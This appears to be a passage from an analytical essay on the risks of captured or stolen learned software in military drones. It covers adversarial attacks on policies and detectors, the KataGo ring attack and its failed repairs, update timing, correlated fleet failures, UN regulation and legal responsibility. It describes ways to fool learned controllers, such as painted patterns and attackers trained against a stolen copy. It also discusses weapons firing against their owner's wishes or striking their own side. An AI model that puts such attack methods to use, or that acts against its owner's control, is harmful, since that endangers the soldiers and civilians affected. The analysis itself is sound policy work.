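The last column is the loss in normal runs divided by the sum of that loss and the gain under attack. For the hopper, that is 980 ÷ (980 + 922). If only one run in ten met such an attack, the ordinary policy would have the better average for all four robots. But an army may care less about its average than about avoiding a disaster in a decisive battle.

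The trade-off may come from the training rather than the task. The paper argues that, in theory, the policy that does best without attacks is also the most robust in most practical tasks. But training against the strongest attacker tends to get stuck on cautious policies that score poorly. The paper proposes varying the attacker's strength, which gave better scores than ordinary hardening both with and without attacks.

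A drone could also carry several policies and switch between them in flight. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) tested this in simulation on a drone avoiding moving obstacles. The drone had one ordinary policy and four hardened ones, which were trained while an adversary supplied between 10 and 40 per cent of each command. A switching rule chose among the policies at random, giving more weight to those whose predicted scores had changed least under simulated attacks. When an attacker falsified the drone's readings, switching improved the average score by about 50 per cent and the number of conflict-free flights by about 5 to 10 per cent, compared with fixed hardened policies.

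The attacks in this test were apparently designed against the ordinary policy, not against the switching rule. An enemy with a full copy of the software would have the rule and all five policies, and could train an attacker against them together. The random choice would then help only if no single attack worked on most of the policies.

### Updating faster than the enemy can respond

Replacing the software regularly might protect an owner who can't find every weakness. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* gives some figures on speed from a case where Russia is the owner and Ukraine is the captor. Researchers under Ukraine's Defence Ministry, who dismantle Russian weapons, estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop. Russia can introduce further modifications after two or three months.

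If Russia changes its drones every three months and a countermeasure takes four, one newer version is already flying when the countermeasure arrives. If the changes come every two months and a countermeasure takes six, three newer versions are flying by then. The researchers call the time before a response is ready a "window of opportunity" for Russia. If every change made the work in progress useless, that window would never close, because Ukraine would never have a countermeasure to the current drone.

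One change rarely cancels every countermeasure. Researchers recently found a magnetometer, a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, in a Geran, one of Russia's long-range attack drones. If it works as they suspect, it could keep the drone on course when Ukraine jams satellite navigation. It would not make the drone harder to shoot down, so work on interceptors would still be useful. Countermeasures can also work on older drones that remain in use. In the Go experiments, an attacker trained against the newest program could usually beat the earlier ones too.

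A captor can sometimes start preparing for a new weapon before it is widely used. In 2025 the institution received an intact Geran-3 with a jet engine, a camera and a modem that relays signals through other drones. Russia did not begin using jet-powered drones against Ukraine daily until the summer of 2026. That would have been enough time to prepare, but the institution could not tell from one aircraft whether Russia would mass-produce the design. Some drones carry the letters "E" or "EE" on their tail fins, which the researchers think stand for "experiment".

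These estimates are for hardware and navigation. With learned software, both sides could move faster. Let T be the time between updates that remove the enemy's current trick, and C the time the enemy needs to obtain the new version, find a trick and get it into the field. The enemy then has a working trick for this share of the time:

(T − C) ÷ T

If the enemy's response time, C, is longer than the interval between updates, T, the trick never works. That is the case with roughly the Ukrainian figures, which are updates every 10 weeks and a response that takes 20. If a stolen copy and a data centre cut the response to three weeks, the trick works 70 per cent of the time. The owner could reduce that to 25 per cent by updating every four weeks.

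An update counts towards T only if it removes the weakness. A hand-written rule stopped KataGo from passing too early, because people could state exactly what it was doing wrong. Nobody has managed to write such a rule for the ring attack. An owner could replace every weight in a detector and still leave it unable to recognise a striped lorry, so the enemy would not have to change anything.

Old attacks can also shorten the search for new ones. Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original attacker and trained it against a version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of repair. After 500 days of computing on one V100 chip, or half a day on a thousand, it was winning over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the unrepaired program. To find out whether an update has worked, its owner should therefore train new attackers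 against it before release, since every one of KataGo's failed repairs would have passed a test against the old attack alone.

### Behaviour held back for war

In peacetime, radar crews transmit on ordinary frequencies with ordinary pulse patterns, because other countries record the signals and use them to program jammers. Many radars also have what the American military calls wartime reserve modes, which crews have long kept secret for use in war. A jammer programmed from peacetime recordings may fail when a radar first uses one of these modes.

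A drone's owner could likewise keep a second detector or policy in reserve. It would have to stay off the drones until the day of use, because an enemy could recover it from one intact wreck. A file the size of Scaleout's detector is easy to send out at short notice. The owner would also have to protect the reserve version from hackers at the developer, where it would be stored with the developer's other files.

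The owner then has to choose between testing the reserve and hiding it. The timing fault in van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor, for example, appeared only in real flight, and software that has never flown where an enemy might watch could have similar faults. The advantage is also brief. The enemy will have recordings and perhaps wrecks after the reserve's first battle, and if it needs three weeks to respond, the advantage lasts only that long.

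How much reserve software helps depends on how it differs from the ordinary software. New weights alone would probably help little, as the RAND experiment suggests. A policy that approaches from another direction, so that the camera photographs an unpainted side of the lorry, might do better. Switching to an infrared camera could also help, but the camera would have to be on the drone already, so anyone who captured the drone would find it.

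### Different software in different drones

An owner can also run different programs on different drones. Suppose half the drones carry one detector and half carry another, and each paint pattern fools only one of the two. A lorry can have only one pattern at a time, so half the drones will recognise it whichever pattern the enemy chooses, even if the enemy has copies of both detectors. With five equally common detectors, and patterns that still fool only one each, four-fifths of the drones would recognise it.

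This works only if no pattern fools all the detectors. Tseng and colleagues tested a similar idea in Go. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis of the board from small neighbouring areas. Its developer had suggested that this might cause the weakness, so the team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The original attacker won only 2.5 per cent of games against the new program at 512 visits. After being retrained against the new program, it won 78 per cent, even at 65,536 visits. The new architecture had protected the program from an existing attack, but an enemy that captured both programs could have adapted the attack to the new one. A human expert could also beat the new program with a ring attack.

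The second program was weaker, too. It needed about 32,768 visits per move to play as well as the best humans, whereas the December 2023 version of KataGo was superhuman with 64. An army that gave half its drones such a program would make them worse on ordinary days, and would have to test and update two programs. Both Go programs had learned by self-play, which may be why they shared the weakness. For drones, the equivalent would be two detectors that learned from the same footage. A camera and a sensor that finds lorries by the heat of their engines would differ more than those two detectors, but the sensor would raise the price of every drone that carried it.

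## Consequences for forces that run one program on many weapons

Most armies will probably keep running one program on every drone of a given type, because mixing programs is costly. Any flaw in that program is then in every drone of that type.

### A thousand drones with one flaw

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, and each has a one-in-ten chance of failing. On average, 100 fail. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is

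√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5

The army will therefore usually lose between 80 and 120 drones, and the chance of losing more than 150 is below one in a million. Now suppose the only danger is a shared flaw that has a one-in-ten chance of disabling every drone. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is

1,000 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 300

because either all the drones fail or none do.

A commander who needs 800 working drones can allow for independent failures by launching 920, which gives a 99.9 per cent chance of having enough. With the shared flaw, the chance is 90 per cent, even if the commander launches 5,000.

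Real fleets would fall somewhere between these cases. If ρ is the correlation between any two drones' failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together), the standard deviation for n drones that each fail with probability p is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

For the 1,000 drones, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 95, ten times the figure for independent failures.

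These formulas treat the failure as random, and so as likely on an unimportant day as on an important one. An enemy who has found the flaw in a stolen copy can wait to exploit it until the day of the main attack, when the chance of failure may be much higher than one in ten.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be in all identical ones. He advises armies to add up the damage that all weapons of a type could do if they failed at the same time. His worst case is mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack their own side. The danger depends on how long a weapon can search for targets as well as on its software. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, while an Israeli Harpy can search for radars for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook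 friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would have far more time to find one.

Shared software also strengthens the case against such weapons in Maschmeyer's *Subverting Skynet*, because an enemy gains more by subverting a program that does more of an army's fighting.

The nearest observed case comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in only 11 engagements. The day after the first loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. Scharre thinks the first error could easily have recurred, and that more aircraft would have been lost if crews had been unable to stop the system. The case supports his claim that identical machines can repeat an error, but it involved no leak or enemy trick, and nobody has publicly reported an enemy disabling a whole fleet of learned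 weapons through a shared flaw.

Human forces have shared weaknesses too. In the Second World War, German submarines used the same type of cipher machine, the Enigma. Captured machines and code books helped Britain read orders to much of the submarine fleet for long periods, so a leak caused a correlated failure in a force made up of people. In the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026), Samuel White, a researcher in military law, cites the recovery of encryption devices in that war as a precedent. An enemy can also capture a training manual and learn how every battalion is supposed to attack.

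A fair comparison between drones and human armies therefore has to assume that both can leak. But as Scharre points out, thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. A stolen manual contains their instructions but, unlike a stolen network, cannot show how they will all react to a particular decoy.

### Foreseeable to its owner but not to its enemy

An army's lawyers and commanders want to know what a weapon will do before anyone launches it, but the commanders also want the enemy not to know. International humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), which makes these requirements harder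 to meet.

A United Nations expert group has been trying to turn this concern into rules. Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A later draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

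The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting soon afterwards, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The drafts are therefore only a guide to what the states agreed.

In November, states meeting in Geneva gave the group two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The ICRC still wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

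Such a ban could still allow some random choices, because the drafts concern a weapon's effects more than its movements. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack one of the military trucks on an otherwise empty two-kilometre stretch of road within 20 minutes. The program uses a secret random seed to choose the approach route and the truck. The commander and an enemy who has read the program can both foresee that the drone will hit a military truck on that road or hit nothing, but the enemy does not know where to put its only interceptor.

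This bounded randomness can satisfy both demands, but only if every option is acceptable by itself. A route over a housing estate is unacceptable even if the drone takes it only one time in ten. But each route the lawyers remove makes the drone easier to stop. An enemy that can block one route stops a tenth of the drones on average when there are ten equally good routes, and half when the lawyers leave only two.

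The software's limits can also leak, because the drone has to carry them. An enemy who learned that the software never attacks within 200 metres of a hospital might park its trucks inside that distance, although the law forbids using a hospital as a shield. Traceability is easier to reconcile with secrecy. If the owner keeps the seed and a record of what the drone's sensors received, investigators can rerun the program after an attack and see why the drone went left.

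Bounded randomness does not prevent unintended errors. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) writes that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. A random dodge with known odds can meet that standard, but a detector that mistakes a striped bus for a missile launcher does not. In a later statement published by UNIDIR, Holland Michel described the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

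Proofs about small networks such as ACAS Xu cover whole ranges of situations, so "unforeseeable" is too strong a word for their behavior. For larger systems, an enemy with a copy may find a failure before the owner does, as outside researchers did with KataGo. The enemy could then predict behavior that would surprise the owner.

Frequent updates also conflict with careful review. Under the December draft, states would review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies and selects targets. An owner who replaced the detector every four weeks to stay ahead of a thief would need 13 reviews a year. Slow reviews would leave the compromised version in use for longer, but reviewers who hurried might miss a new danger to civilians.

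### When either side may act early

An owner may not know that its software has leaked, and an enemy who has the software may try to keep the owner from finding out. Both happened in the Second World War, although with a cipher rather than learned software. The German navy investigated the security of Enigma several times and kept concluding that it was safe. The Allies sometimes sent aircraft to "discover" ships whose positions they already knew from decoded messages, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft.

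The thief may not know whether the owner has changed the software. Suppose an update has a 20 per cent chance each month of removing the thief's best trick. After six months, the chance that the trick still works is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. On these figures, a thief that saves the trick for a decisive moment, as Comiter expects, will probably lose it. In a war, the thief can check fresh wrecks for changes, but in a crisis before the fighting starts it may have no wrecks to check and have to guess.

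An owner who suspects a leak might also want to use its drones before the enemy learns to beat them. Suppose its leaders think war will come anyway with probability p. Let W be the cost of a war, and L the expected extra cost of fighting it later with compromised drones. Attacking now costs W, and waiting costs p × (W + L) on average. Attacking first looks cheaper only if

p > W ÷ (W + L)

If W is 100 and L is 3, the leaders would have to be more than 97 per cent sure that war was coming. If the army depends on its drones and L is 80, 56 per cent would be enough. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out law, morality and the chance to fix the software. But it shows why relying heavily on one program could make a suspected leak more dangerous.

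A leak the owner doesn't know about can also make both sides expect to win, because the owner still relies on its drones and the thief believes it has a way to defeat them. The thief cannot easily use this advantage to deter the owner, because demonstrating the method would show the owner what to repair.

Autonomous weapons could start a war without a leader deciding to. Scharre argues that states might send them on patrol during a crisis because no crew is at risk, and that one might fire against its owner's wishes. He uses the term "behavioural hacking" for exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour. With a stolen copy of the control software, an enemy could search for an approach that makes a patrol drone fire, then provoke the drone so that its owner appeared to have attacked first.

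Stock markets offer a real but disputed example of behavioural hacking. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent in minutes. American prosecutors later charged a London-based trader with market manipulation, and he pleaded guilty. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but Scharre notes that nobody can halt a war in this way.

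*Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, by Leys, recalls the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the Soviet submarine officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to approve a nuclear torpedo launch because he did not believe the Americans were attacking. Leys thinks it is impossible to know in advance how autonomous weapons would behave in such a confrontation, but he argues that with the right rules they could help prevent escalation. An owner can order a drone to hold its fire even under attack, because it has no crew to protect. An enemy who knows exactly what makes the drone fire can also avoid provoking it by accident, so the owner might publish that part of the policy in a crisis.

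The dangers of a stolen learned controller in a crisis remain an argument. No publicly known crisis has turned on one.

### Allies and export customers

Every organisation that holds a copy can lose it. If each of ten allied armies has an independent 3 per cent chance of leaking the software in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

A leak from the ally with the weakest security then exposes all ten armies to the same trick. In return, the allies share the cost of development, can exchange drones and spare parts, and have more engineers looking for faults. They can keep some of these benefits without sharing everything with every member. For example, an ally may need the compiled program and the right to set mission data, but not the simulator or the training footage.

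Exporters often sell a weaker version of a weapon and keep the best one. This protects the owner of learned software less than it might seem, because attacks found against an old or related program sometimes work on the current one, as in Go. Export also exposes the buyer, because the supplier may help the buyer's enemy. In the 1982 Falklands War, Argentina attacked British ships with French aircraft and missiles. John Nott, then Britain's defence secretary, later wrote that France had provided aircraft of the types Argentina flew for British pilots to train against. A supplier of learned drones could give the buyer's enemy the software itself and the simulator used to train it.

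Governments may respond by guarding the technology more closely. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that they may restrict the movement of researchers, research and AI services to gain a military advantage. But a buyer's lawyers need to understand a weapon before they can approve it, which is harder if the buyer can see only its inputs and outputs. The December draft encourages states to exchange practices for legal reviews, while allowing for national security and commercial secrecy.

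Under the same draft, states should not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. It makes an exception for training and for developing countermeasures, but states may keep only the minimum quantity they need and must destroy it afterwards. An inspector who watches a state destroy its drones can still hardly prove that the state has deleted every copy of a 10.7-megabyte file.

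The draft has no rule on protecting the software from theft, although principles that states endorsed in 2019 mention hacking and proliferation as risks to consider when developing or buying such weapons. Stealing a weapon's weights from its developer is a matter for both autonomous weapons and cyber operations, and the UN's separation of the two subjects may be one reason for the gap. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* found in 2017 that the UN discussed them in separate forums, with virtually no overlap between the experts.

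### Captured software as war booty

An army may keep the enemy military property it captures. White argues in an article for the Lieber Institute that this rule covers an AI model inside a drone as well as the drone. The captor would be as free to extract and reverse-engineer the model as it is to dismantle a captured radar. White relies partly on the 1907 Hague Regulations, which allow an army to seize movable state property that can support military operations.

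A captor can also use its own data to retrain the model, then put it into a different weapon. White compares this to inheriting an opponent's experience, because the weights contain what the model learned from years of data. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict, requires member states to review new weapons. White asks whether a retrained model counts as a new weapon, since the original owner's review may no longer be much use. A captor who only runs the copy in a simulator seems less likely to need such a review, because the copy is a research tool.

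This argument concerns property captured in war. It does not settle whether a state may steal the same weights from a company in peacetime.

### Who answers for a misdirected drone

If a painted pattern makes a drone miss a military truck and hit a market, each side can blame the other. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, see a grey area in the responsibility of commanders and operators for autonomous weapons. A deliberate countermeasure like this makes responsibility even harder to settle.

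Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, proposes a test based on what the maker of the countermeasure could foresee. An army may normally deceive its enemy, and whoever launched the drone remains the attacker. But if the countermeasure itself counts as an attack, its maker must also distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions. Kwik sorts countermeasures by their purpose:

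| What the countermeasure is meant to make the weapon do | Is it an attack by its maker? |
|---|---|
| Strike its owner's forces | Yes |
| Strike civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Fire at false targets of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook real targets | Usually not |
| Make errors of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |

Other experts would hold the maker responsible less often. The *Oslo Manual* (2020), a statement of the law by a group of specialists, holds the maker responsible for choosing the weapon's target or intending it to strike indiscriminately. If the maker merely foresees indiscriminate strikes, an attacker's duties appear to stay with the weapon's owner. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, similarly describes a "parry", which turns a weapon away from its target without choosing another. Kwik would hold the maker responsible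 more often than the manual does because even a careful owner may be unable to detect the pattern before it works.

A stolen copy could therefore increase the thief's legal responsibility. A driver who paints stripes on a lorry to divert a drone has little idea where it will go instead. But suppose an army first tests the stripes in 10,000 simulated attacks, and in 800 of them the drone flies on and hits a nearby market. The army could no longer claim that it couldn't have known, although it might argue that its simulator was unreliable. Under Kwik's test, using the stripes beside that market could count as an attack, even if the army only wanted to save its lorry. An army that chose not to run the simulation would still have a duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

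An enemy with the copy could also check which label the detector gives a soldier disguised with a particular pattern, which is often impossible without it. Feigning protected status to avoid an attack can be perfidy, a forbidden kind of deception. Kwik leans towards the view that only a person can be deceived in this way, so making a detector label a soldier as Red Cross staff would not count unless it also misled a human operator, but he accepts that others could disagree. The enemy could use the copy to choose a pattern that produces no protected label.

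The drone's owner must monitor its weapons and step in if they endanger civilians, even when the countermeasure counts as the other side's attack. Kwik limits this duty to countermeasures that the owner could foresee and identify. An owner who knows that the software has leaked has good reason to expect countermeasures, and would find it harder to justify launching the same version again without new tests.
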